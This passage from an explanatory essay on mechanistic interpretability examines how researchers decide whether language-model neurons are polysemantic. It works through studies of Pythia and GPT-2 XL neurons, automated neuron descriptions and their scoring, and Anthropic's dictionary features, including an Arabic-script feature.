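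A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 100,000 tokens include 1,000 from paper titles and 1,200 from section titles, and the neuron fires on all 2,200 and nothing else. Its precision for paper titles is 45%. If it is instead tested on the 1,000 paper-title tokens and 3,000 tokens drawn at random from the rest, only about 36 of the 3,000 will come from section titles, so precision rises to about 97% and F1 to 0.98. A separate set of negatives from section titles would expose the problem, but only if the researcher thinks to include them. Since paper titles and section titles are both headings, the neuron is better described as having one broader role than as polysemantic.

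The same thing happened with neurons that seemed to detect particular types of athlete. The probes used only the activations on people's surnames, so they could not distinguish a neuron for baseball players from one for baseball. Gurnee and colleagues then averaged each neuron's activation over every occurrence of each token in the vocabulary. Most of the neurons responded to words about a sport in general, including its players' names.

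The exception was the hockey neuron, which looked more like a neuron for Canada, probably because being Canadian is a good predictor of playing hockey among athletes. Testing the neuron on Finnish hockey players and Canadian novelists would show whether it responds to hockey or to Canada.

### One role, several related roles or unrelated roles

Neuron 8915 could have two unrelated roles, one for passive verbs and one for certain prepositions. It could instead have a single role that school grammar has no name for, such as marking the words of a passive construction. Or it could combine several narrower but related roles. Gurnee and colleagues call this last kind of neuron "faceted" and give the example of a cutlery neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons.

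One could test the single-role interpretation by comparing the neuron's activation on "by" in three new phrases: "a letter written by Mary", "a novel by Mary" and "a house by the river". If it fires only in the first, the passive construction explains both the verbs and the prepositions. If it fires in all three, the prepositions need a separate explanation.

Gurnee and colleagues also suggest examining a neuron's inputs by taking texts that strongly activate it and clustering the vectors that enter its layer. A single cluster would suggest that the neuron has one role. Several clusters would fit either a faceted neuron or one with unrelated roles. The researcher would then have to judge whether the clusters share a meaning, which Gurnee and colleagues admit is subjective.

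Ablating the neuron separately for each trigger would make that judgement less subjective, since it would show whether later layers use the neuron's output differently in different contexts. If removing the neuron on verbs, participles and prepositions always weakened the same kind of prediction, the triggers would look like parts of one role. If the effects were unrelated, the neuron would be polysemantic even by the stricter definition of Barez and colleagues. If removing it had an effect only on verbs, the firing on prepositions would be harmless noise. Gurnee and colleagues describe only activations for neurons 8915 and 7566, so the question remains open.

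Checking logit weights takes less work, and it helped explain some neurons that always fire on the punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons seem to predict words that open a sentence, rather than capitalised words in general. They raise the scores of most tokens that begin with a capital letter and lower those of most lowercase tokens. The capitalised tokens they raise most include "Finally" and "However", while the capitalised tokens they lower most include chemical elements, proper nouns and the joined-up names common in computer code.

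A few lowercase tokens also go up, including "amazon" and "wordpress". Gurnee and colleagues infer that the neurons help to build web addresses, where a dot comes before a lowercase name. Someone who looked only at sentence endings would have missed this possible second role. Only an ablation on web addresses could show whether the model relies on these neurons there.

### When one neuron fails and several succeed

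Sometimes a probe with several neurons detects a property well when no single neuron does. Superposition predicts this, but so does composition, in which the model builds a property out of simpler ones that have their own neurons.

Suppose a layer has one neuron for each of five sports, and a dataset contains equal numbers of athletes from each. The best single neuron for "athlete" then has a recall of 20% and an F1 of at most 0.33. The sum of all five detects every athlete, even though none of the neurons is polysemantic. With superposition, several neurons would fire on the same athlete, and each would also fire on unrelated things. Counting how many neurons fire at once can therefore distinguish superposition from a set of neurons that each detect a separate category.

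Counting doesn't work when a property combines others, like the living female footballer in the previous section, because all the neurons involved fire together, just as they would in superposition. The researcher has to test the parts separately. If a neuron accurately detects women in general, its contribution to detecting a narrower category isn't evidence that it is polysemantic.

A successful probe may not show that the model represents the property. Olah (2023) imagines in *Distributed Representations* a network with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A linear probe can detect "red" by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, even though the network has no feature for red.

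Olah also argues that composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. Four neurons that are each on or off have 16 possible patterns. They can represent four properties that combine freely, or 16 objects that never occur together, but not both. A verb can be passive, past and negated at once, so by this argument grammatical properties are worse candidates for superposition than the two-word phrases that activate neuron 111.

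### Later studies of grammar in language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how a model's units fail to match grammatical categories. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1B chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". They reduced the main pathway to one attention head and 18 MLP neurons, ten of which act at the subject noun. Those ten activate strongly on plural subjects, but only about as much on singular subjects as on words that are not nouns. They are better described as plural detectors, although a probe that compared only singular and plural nouns could suggest that they encode both values of grammatical number.

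Unlike the work on neuron 8915, this study included causal tests. Yao and colleagues measured the difference in log probability between the correct and incorrect verb, which averaged 3.48. Replacing the activations of the whole pathway with their averages reduced it to 0.76. Replacing them with activations from the matching sentence with the opposite number turned it into −2.29, against −3.48 when the model simply read that other sentence. The two effects are

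(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78% and (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

The attention head alone accounts for 67% and 68%, so the neurons contribute much less than these totals. The tests cover only agreement, so any of the 18 neurons could have an unrelated role in other contexts.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found the same asymmetry in Pythia-70M using dictionary features. When they removed plural features from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs. The corresponding singular features had less effect. Linguists call such a system privative, meaning that one value has a marker and the other is its absence. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results. Some of Pythia's features appeared on plural nouns without affecting the verb.

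Evidence that broader grammatical categories share units is mixed. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested 67 English constructions in seven models. For each construction, they selected the 1% of units whose activation strength differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On average, different types of agreement, such as "the keys are" and "these keys", shared 15% to 23% of these units with each other and 6% to 8% with other constructions. Different constructions with quantifiers shared very few units, although textbooks group them together.

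However, swapping words without breaking any grammatical rule gave units that had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, not far below the lowest figure for agreement. The main results are also weak evidence about MLP neurons because they concern coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

Two seemingly unrelated triggers may also share a word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied 407 words with several meanings in nine models, including Pythia-6.9B. MLP activations were more alike for one word with two meanings, such as "bank" for a lender and for a riverside, than for two different words with the same meaning. A neuron that fires on both kinds of "bank" may therefore detect the word itself. Shared words explain only some cases. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted a standard measure of polysemanticity to account for shared words in GPT-2,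 only about 10% of the neurons the original measure had flagged changed category. Shared words also can't explain neuron 111, since "prime factors" and "Schönheit" have no word in common.

The method of measurement can also make a neuron's role ambiguous. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) looks for MLP neurons whose activity repeats at the rate of sentences, of phrases or of both, and finds all three kinds in six models. The neurons that follow both rates do not necessarily have two roles, because any signal that repeats once per sentence can also have peaks at multiples of that rate. For example, if every sentence has two phrases of equal length, a neuron that fires only on the first word of each sentence can also show a peak at the phrase rate.

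Saying that a neuron "does not fire" can be misleading, because Pythia uses GELU, which turns many negative inputs into small negative activations instead of zero. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected the roughly 1% of neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B whose values before the activation function had the most unusual distributions. When they set only those neurons' negative values to zero, the models became much worse at distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. As a control, they did the same to between 20% and 50% of the other neurons, enough to damage general text prediction equally, and this left the models' grammatical ability largely intact.

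Neuron 7566 could likewise have one negative activation on passive verbs and a different one on nouns, and later layers could use the difference. Precision and recall would not capture this because they depend only on whether a neuron fires.

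## GPT-2 neurons that one description does not fit

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. The model has 48 MLP layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 neurons in all. The Pythia studies mostly worked in the other direction, starting with a property, such as passive verbs, and looking for neurons that detect it.

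No single short description should fit a neuron that fires on unrelated things, so a neuron with a poor description might be polysemantic. Most of the descriptions were poor. But a neuron with one role can also get a poor description, and a polysemantic neuron can get one that scores well.

### Describing, simulating and scoring

GPT-4 first reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation marked on each token, and writes a description. GPT-4 then gets only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The researchers call this step simulation. If a is the real activation and s the simulated one, the score is their correlation:

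score = average of (a − mean of a)(s − mean of s) / (σ_a σ_s)

where σ is the standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability*, their course notes on the study, that the descriptions came from the top 20 of 50,000 passages. Scoring used five top passages and five random ones, because most neurons fire so rarely that random passages alone contain little activity. This choice favours mixed neurons, because the top passages may all show the same role, and a weaker role counts against the description only if one of the five random passages contains it. Atkinson and Feucht explain that the team wanted to test the method as if someone had already solved polysemanticity.

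OpenAI reports in its summary of the study that the "vast majority" of the descriptions still scored poorly, but that over 1,000 neurons reached 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, reached that score.

The descriptions reportedly captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. The share of variance captured is the square of the correlation, so this threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.71, not 0.5. The figure is consistent with a separate remark by Atkinson and Feucht that a score of 0.718 is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of the neurons.

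Correlation measures only whether a description predicts activations. Bills and colleagues also devised a score based on ablation. They ran GPT-2 XL with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones, and measured how far the next-token predictions moved. They then did the same with the neuron fixed at its average. Writing D_sim and D_mean for the two average distances between the altered predictions and the original ones,

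ablation score = 1 − D_sim / D_mean

If the simulated activations change the predictions by 0.002 and the average changes them by 0.010, the score is 0.8. An error that does not affect the predictions does not lower the score, which brings this measure closer to the stricter definition of polysemanticity used by Barez and colleagues. But the measure still averages over all the text, so a rare second role hardly affects it. It also takes much more computation than correlation, which the team mostly used after finding it a reasonable substitute.

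### What a low score can mean

A simplified case shows how different faults affect the score. Suppose that the neuron and the simulation are each either on or off, and that both are rarely on. The correlation is then approximately

(tokens where both are on) / √(tokens where the neuron is on × tokens where the simulation is on)

| Invented case | Neuron on | Simulation on | Both on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
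| One role, accurate description | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Two equal and unrelated roles, description of one | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.71 |
| One role, description much too broad | 100 | 400 | 100 | 0.50 |
| One role, description mostly wrong | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15 |

The mixed neuron scores higher than either of the badly described neurons with a single role. A neuron with m equal roles would score 1/√m if its description captured one of them perfectly. Neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL scored 0.147 on average. If mixing were the only cause, a neuron with that score would have about 46 equal roles. Some neurons may be that mixed, but it seems more likely that poor descriptions account for much of the shortfall from a perfect score.

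Several of the study's results suggest that the describer limited the scores. Larger models wrote better descriptions than smaller ones, and humans wrote better ones than GPT-4. Scores also rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its description using the neuron's activations on them. The simulator also performed worse than humans.

Other results suggest that the neurons themselves contribute to the low scores. Changing the studied model's activation function improved the scores. Scores were also lower in later layers and much lower in larger models. But later layers and larger models could have more polysemantic neurons or just more abstract ones, and the scores are not enough to tell which.

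According to OpenAI, a neuron that one description does not fit might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people don't understand or have no words for. Several neurons that the team picked out by hand seem to represent a single concept that is hard to identify. One is a "pattern break" neuron, which fires on tokens that interrupt a pattern, such as a word in a list of numbers or a number in a list of words. Its top examples could look unrelated to anyone who compared only the tokens.

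Another example is a "don't stop" neuron. The team member who found it was also the first to notice that GPT-4's descriptions tended to be too broad. EleutherAI gives a similar example, a unit that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers every case where the unit fires, but also many where it doesn't. Simulation scoring penalizes this kind of error only lightly because a handful of random passages will rarely contain "stop".

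Bills and colleagues also looked for directions in layer 10 that were easier to describe than its neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations from the description, and then adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulation. After repeating these steps, they reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests that the layer contains describable information that no single neuron captures. However, the comparison favors the directions, because the procedure adjusts them to fit their descriptions and leaves the neurons unchanged. Bricken and colleagues later used Anthropic's Claude to apply the describe-and-simulate method to dictionary features.

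### Testing the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues examined 300 of the neurons that had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron's description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the description covered and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the description covered that text. They counted any activation above zero as firing.

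On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of the text on which the neurons fired. The paper treats the description as the predictor, so it calls the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of how the terms are used for the Pythia neurons. The average F1 was 0.56. Among these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), but all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

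GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to days of the week. The neuron fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class, but not on "Thursday" in one about groceries. It also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence, which could indicate a second, unrelated role. The test does not distinguish between barely active and strongly active, so this could also be a weak response to something connected with dates.

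Huang and colleagues show with a small calculation how a wrong description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top passages all contain "2000", so the error comes to light only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a fraction p of passages contain it, the probability of that is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

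If a mixed neuron's second trigger is too weak to appear among the top passages and occurs in one passage in 1,000, the score will not reflect it about 99.5% of the time. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has only one role.

The descriptions can be ambiguous. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's dataset contain the words "related to". If a neuron described as responding to "pizza and related food items" also fires on "mozzarella", it is unclear whether GPT-4's description predicts this. Huang and colleagues doubt that ordinary language is precise enough to describe neurons and suggest that something like a programming language might work better.

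They also tested whether the described neurons affect the model's answers. In one illustration, the model gets the prompt "The year after 2023 is", with one neuron's activation copied from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron represents the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The actual tasks involved unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tense and capital cities. For each concept, they ranked neurons by GPT-4's score and swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on.

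On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, though neurons for numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the concept had much more effect than either group. In the first layer, the top 20% by that measure, more than 1,000 neurons, accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

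This is strong evidence against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence about whether the neurons are mixed. A neuron that fires equally on every year would fail the test even if it had no other role, because swapping its activation for 2000 with its activation for 2023 would change nothing. A neuron that supplies a small part of the evidence for an answer would also fail.

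### Several descriptions for one neuron

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf and colleagues (2025) gave each neuron five descriptions instead of one. They averaged the neuron's activations over each passage of up to 512 tokens and collected 1,000 passages from the top 1%. They then converted each passage into a vector that represents its meaning, grouped the vectors into five clusters, and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster. They rated a neuron as more polysemantic the more its five descriptions differed.

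One example is neuron 3815 in layer 47, the last MLP layer of GPT-2 XL. In its study, OpenAI had labelled this neuron "possibly monosemantic". The neuron's new descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. Another neuron counted as monosemantic because almost all of its clusters got nearly the same description, units of time.

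To test the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues generated text to match each one and measured how often it activated the neuron more strongly than control text did. Chance is 0.5. They repeated the test after reassigning descriptions at random between neurons. For the GPT-2 XL neurons in the test, the averages were:

| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the neuron's own clusters | 0.85 | 0.65 |
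| Taken at random from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The best of five new descriptions of a neuron scored 0.85, while OpenAI's single descriptions scored 0.64. Choosing the best of five attempts raises the score, and even the best of five random descriptions scored 0.65. The fairer comparison is therefore between 0.85 and 0.65, which is still a substantial gain. The average new description was no more accurate than OpenAI's.

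The method always produces five clusters, however many roles the neuron has. The clusters also depend on the topic of each whole passage, but a neuron may respond to only a few of its tokens. A neuron that fired on the word "a" in every kind of text could get one cluster for recipes and another for court reports. The text given to Gemini has the most active tokens highlighted, which should limit this problem, and similar descriptions give a low polysemanticity score. But the descriptions of neuron 3815 could still overlap, because a sentence like "A few years ago I had a terrible landlord" contains a time period, a personal experience and two indefinite articles. Testing the neuron on each of these separately would help show whether it has one role or three.

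The method did less well on Llama 3.1 8B, where the best descriptions averaged 0.71 and all five together 0.52. Kopf and colleagues considered only positive activations, which leaves out half of what a gated neuron can do. Their polysemanticity score correlated highly with human judgement, but that test involved one co-author rating six cases. More recent systems refine several descriptions in turn by checking them against the neuron's activations. *NeuronScope* (Liu and Miao, 2026) does this with a team of AI agents.

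### Separating concepts by strength of activation

A mixed neuron might have moderate activations for one concept and high activations for another. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, therefore propose assigning concepts to parts of a neuron's activation range. However, they use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the vector that a whole transformer layer outputs, and their GPT-2 examples are numbered below 768, the length of that vector in the smallest GPT-2 model. These coordinates belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, rather than to an MLP layer's neurons.

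Researchers took models that can classify text, including versions of GPT-2 they had trained for the purpose, and ranked the coordinates by average absolute activation on each class. They counted a coordinate as polysemantic if it was in the top 30% for more than one class. On IMDB film reviews, the top 30% of coordinates for positive and negative reviews overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected for two sets chosen at random.

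Both classes are English film reviews that share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so this overlap is not evidence of unrelated concepts. A coordinate that is large on all text will be in both sets, and so will one that responds to reviews of any kind. Using absolute values also means that a coordinate that was always +5 on positive reviews and −5 on negative ones would count as polysemantic, even though it would perfectly detect a single property, sentiment.

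The same doubt applies to the news data, where coordinates 480 and 675 in GPT-2 were both in the top 5% for all four topics (world news, sport, business, and science and technology). The values of coordinate 480 differed somewhat between topics, while those of coordinate 675 overlapped completely. A coordinate with the same values on every topic is more likely to be unrelated to topic than to represent all four.

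Haider and colleagues then tried to erase one class at a time. For each coordinate, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its values on that class. They set the coordinate to zero only when its value fell between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ. For comparison, they set the same coordinates to zero on all inputs. In GPT-2 both versions covered half of the layer's coordinates:

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy lost on the erased class | Accuracy lost on other classes |
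|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Whole coordinate | 87.1 points | 15.5 points |
| News topics | Range only | 84.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Encyclopedia categories | Whole coordinate | 81.0 points | 15.4 points |
| Encyclopedia categories | Range only | 78.2 points | 1.5 points |

Limiting the change to a range does much less damage to the other classes. It also did less damage to general text prediction in Llama 3.2 3B. Part of the benefit probably comes from changing fewer values. A useful control would set the same number of values to zero, regardless of range.

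The method works only to the extent that the classes occupy different ranges, and these often overlap. In GPT-2, about two thirds of the comparisons between two classes showed an overlap below 25% on the encyclopedia data, but half showed an overlap above 50% on the news data. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot completely separate the concepts. The "for example" neuron in Pythia-12B suggests that ranges can matter in MLP neurons too, but neuron 111 of Pythia-70M fires on so many phrases that they could hardly all have separate ranges.

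### Neurons that recur across training runs

If a neuron represents something important in the data, training the same model again from a different random start might produce a similar neuron. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) expected such recurring neurons to be monosemantic more often than others. These are ordinary MLP neurons, unlike the coordinates above.

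They used five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in the first version, they looked for the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. With so many candidates, some correlation will arise by chance, so they also found the best match among random blends of the other model's neurons. A neuron counts as universal if

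average over the other four models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random blend) > 0.5

In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. In GPT2-small, the figure was 4.16%.

Many of these neurons have clear roles. Some fire on one particular word, and others fire when the previous token contains a comma. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron fires most strongly on that letter and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. Others respond to places in Canada or to medical text.

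The universal neurons also have the statistics one would expect from neurons that each respond to one specific thing. Their inputs to the activation function are usually negative and occasionally very positive, while those of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve. This shows that universal neurons fire rarely and strongly, but a neuron that fired strongly on two rare, unrelated things would produce the same pattern.

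Two neurons from different models can also be highly correlated and still differ. Suppose both fire on the same 100 tokens, and each also fires on 25 unrelated tokens of its own. By the approximation used earlier, their correlation is 100/125, or 0.8, even though a fifth of each neuron's activity is unrelated to its main role. Gurnee and colleagues raise a similar possibility within one model, where neurons that look like duplicates may share a common feature but each also respond to a different set of rarer ones. These near-duplicates usually had somewhat different weights, which is consistent with this explanation but also with each neuron separately estimating the same thing.

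Failing the test doesn't show that a neuron is mixed either. One training run might produce a neuron for Canada while another run produces a neuron for North America, and each neuron would have a single role.

Some universal neurons would be hard to describe from their inputs but have a clear effect on the output. Some late-layer neurons, for example, lower the scores of related tokens, such as years. Those that suppress years fire more often when the next token actually is a year, perhaps because they correct for overconfidence when a year is plausible but not certain. The text before a year can be about anything, so anyone describing such a neuron only from the tokens it fires on might conclude that it is polysemantic.

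Gurnee and colleagues think neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT2-medium adjusts the model's confidence, a role that a description of the topics that activate it would miss. The neuron's output vector has almost no direct effect on the relative scores of tokens. But the vector is long, and the model rescales the residual stream before it calculates the scores, so adding the vector shrinks everything else. When they fixed the neuron at higher activations, the model's predictions became less certain while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed, although in some cases a higher activation made the model more certain.

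### Neurons after pruning and retraining

A neuron could also become mixed because training gives it a new function. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small models, including DistilBERT and GPT-2, to recognise names in text. They ranked the units in each model by how differently each unit responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and trained the model again. DistilBERT's F1 score on the task fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data.

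The units here are again coordinates of each layer's output, not MLP neurons. The paper places unit 4148 of DistilBERT in layer 5. This fits a numbering that starts from the input layer and has 768 units per layer, in which layer 5 runs from 3,840 to 4,607. DistilBERT has 3,072 MLP neurons per layer, so if the numbering counted MLP neurons, unit 4148 would be in the second MLP layer.

Lo and colleagues present neuron 4148 as a case where old and new concepts mix. Before pruning, the five tokens that activated it most were "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After pruning and eight passes of retraining, they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". The second list is arguably more coherent, since four of its five words describe where someone or something is from. This suggests the neuron was at least as mixed before pruning as after retraining.

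A second experiment, which pruned units for people's names, gives a better example. Unit 2405's top five tokens had been "exist", "investment", "halt", "substitution" and "dog". After retraining, "exist" was still first, but the list also included "Hoover" and "Spencer". The unit does seem to have gained an unrelated response to names, although the top five tokens leave out nearly all of its activity.

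It is also unclear how well the ranking identified the units that matter. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, removing the half of the units ranked highest for place names lowered F1 from 0.434 to 0.385, but removing a random half lowered it much more, from 0.443 to 0.219.

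## A one-layer transformer neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean

The neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text belongs to a language model with only 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained the model to test whether dictionary features describe an MLP layer better than its neurons do. OpenAI's low scores for GPT-2 XL neurons could partly reflect poor descriptions. The Anthropic study, by contrast, scored neurons and features the same way, so poor descriptions or harsh scoring should lower the scores of both.

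### The model and the neuron

The model has one attention module followed by one ReLU MLP layer, with a 128-dimensional residual stream, and was trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. No layer follows the MLP, so each neuron's output affects the logits directly, apart from a final rescaling. A neuron's logit weights therefore capture nearly all of its effect, whereas in a deep model they can miss most of what an early neuron does.

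To build the dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues ran the model on 40 million passages and recorded the activations of its 512 neurons on 250 tokens from each. They trained each autoencoder on about 8 billion of the resulting activation vectors. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. Of these, 168 never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Their analysis excludes both groups, leaving 3,636 features.

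The study uses the citations neuron as an illustration, while its detailed case studies cover features and the neurons most similar to them. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic's announcement of the work, uses the neuron to argue that individual neurons have no consistent relationship to the network's behaviour. That describes the neuron's inputs better than its effects. Because its output vector is fixed, it raises and lowers the same tokens in every context, but whether those tokens are plausible depends on the context. If they aren't, the rest of the model has to cancel the unwanted part within the same layer, because there are no later layers to do it.

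The neuron therefore probably also meets Barez and colleagues' stricter definition of polysemantic, which requires a neuron to affect the model's behaviour for each concept. It would fail to meet this definition only if, for some of the four kinds of text, its activations were too weak to affect the model's behaviour or other neurons always cancelled them.

### Blinded scores for neurons and features

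Adam Jermyn, one of the study's authors, scored a random selection of units without knowing which were neurons and which were features. For each unit he first formed an interpretation from passages across its whole activation range and from the tokens it makes more likely. He then gave points on five questions:

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the annotator in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
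| How well do the strongly activating tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some of those tokens don't fit, is there a gap in size between their effects and the effects on tokens that do? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, not 15, because full marks for the likelier tokens leave nothing for the question about misfits to measure.

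Bricken and colleagues thought their earlier work had relied too much on the examples that activated a neuron most, which can make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic. This time they divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. If a neuron's maximum is 11, activations near 10 then count as much as activations near 2, even if they are a thousand times rarer. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 units.

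The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective. Feature intervals with high activations fitted the interpretation better than those with low activations. The team suggested that a feature's direction may be slightly wrong, which would show up mostly when the feature is weakly active.

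As with OpenAI's scores, a low score can have causes other than polysemanticity. A neuron with four clear roles could score as low as one with no pattern, or one whose single role the annotator doesn't recognise. In a comment on the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a reader imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. Its activation rises when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the researcher wrongly concludes that it is polysemantic.

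The scores also depend on one annotator, who had helped write the questions. Blinding reduces the risk of bias, but an experienced annotator might have been able to tell neurons from features by how often their activations were zero. On the random text that the team used for its automated tests, 54% of neuron activations were zero, compared with 88% of feature activations. The gap between 0 and 12 is too large for a slight bias to explain, but it is hard to know how closely a second annotator would have agreed with the individual scores.

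### Automated checks

Bricken and colleagues also had Claude 2, an Anthropic language model, describe features and neurons and predict their activations. They followed OpenAI's method but changed the test passages, because top-activating and random passages mostly test whether a description distinguishes strong activations from zero. Claude predicted activations for 60 nine-token examples, including 24 from lower parts of the activation range and 20 that showed strongly activating tokens outside their usual contexts. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and real activations. Features again scored much higher than neurons.

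This advantage depends on giving rare activations extra weight. When the team weighted the examples by how common they are in ordinary text, many features fell to almost zero, while the neurons' scores changed relatively little. The reason is that a rarely active unit leaves almost no room for false alarms. Suppose that a feature fires on 100 tokens in a million and that its description covers all 100 but also 1,000 others. Using the approximation from the GPT-2 scores, the correlation is only

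100 / √(100 × 1,100) ≈ 0.30

The description is wrong about 0.1% of the text. The same number of mistakes would hardly affect the score of a neuron that fires on half of all tokens. Bricken and colleagues reasonably preferred the unweighted scores, since the weighted version rewards descriptions that almost always predict zero.

Another test checked whether a unit's description could be used to predict its effect on the model's output. Claude received the description and 100 vocabulary tokens. Half were random, and half ranked from about 10th to 60th among the tokens whose scores the unit raises most. For each token, Claude had to predict whether it could plausibly come next after the unit fired. Average accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The median neuron reached only 53%, so a minority of neurons must have done much better than the rest.

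These figures are low even for mixed neurons. Suppose a neuron raises two unrelated groups of tokens equally and its description covers one of them perfectly. Claude would accept 25 of the 50 raised tokens and reject all 50 random ones, for an accuracy of 75%. The typical neuron scored far lower, although Claude had seen its ten most strongly raised tokens when writing the description. Either most neurons have many small effects or the descriptions were poor, and the test can't show which. High automated scores also call for caution. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) warns that they don't guarantee that features reflect anything complex the model has learned, and Bricken and colleagues already had some reason for concern from a control with shuffled weights.

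### The Arabic-script feature and its nearest neuron

Some neurons have clear roles, so an autoencoder could get good features by copying the clearest neurons. Bricken and colleagues checked for this with a few features whose subject a program can recognise. They admit they chose these features because they were easy to analyse.

One of them, feature 3450, responds to Arabic script, which Arabic, Persian and Urdu all use. To measure this, the team gave each string s the score

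ln [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)] = ln [P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script)]

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. If a string consists entirely of Arabic characters, P(Arabic script | s) is 1 and the score is ln(1/0.0013), about 6.6. If the string contains any other character, the team set the probability to 10⁻¹⁰, which makes the score about −16.4. The test is slightly too strict because it counts spaces and punctuation in an Arabic sentence as non-Arabic.

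By this measure, 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires are in Arabic script, about 620 times the share in the training data. Arabic script makes up 25% of the tokens where the feature is barely active and 98% of those where its activation is above 5.

The feature doesn't fire on all Arabic text. Another Arabic feature fires instead on several occurrences of the prefix "al-" ("the"). The model's vocabulary also splits some Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature usually fires only on the second. Its activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the Arabic-script test over about 40 million tokens.

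Whether this makes it monosemantic depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use: a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays one causal role or can't be split into smaller parts. At high activations, the Arabic feature easily meets the first. It does less well on reliable detection because it misses part of the script, which other features cover.

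To find a neuron that responds to Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues searched every neuron's top 20 examples. They found only one passage in Arabic script. Of that neuron's other 19 examples, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic script.

The Arabic feature's direction has length one, so the squares of its coefficients on the 512 neurons add up to 1. If the feature were a copy of one neuron, that neuron's coefficient would be 1 and the others 0. If it were spread evenly, each coefficient would have a size of 1/√512, or about 0.044. The feature has 27 coefficients of at least 0.1 in size, and the three largest are all negative.

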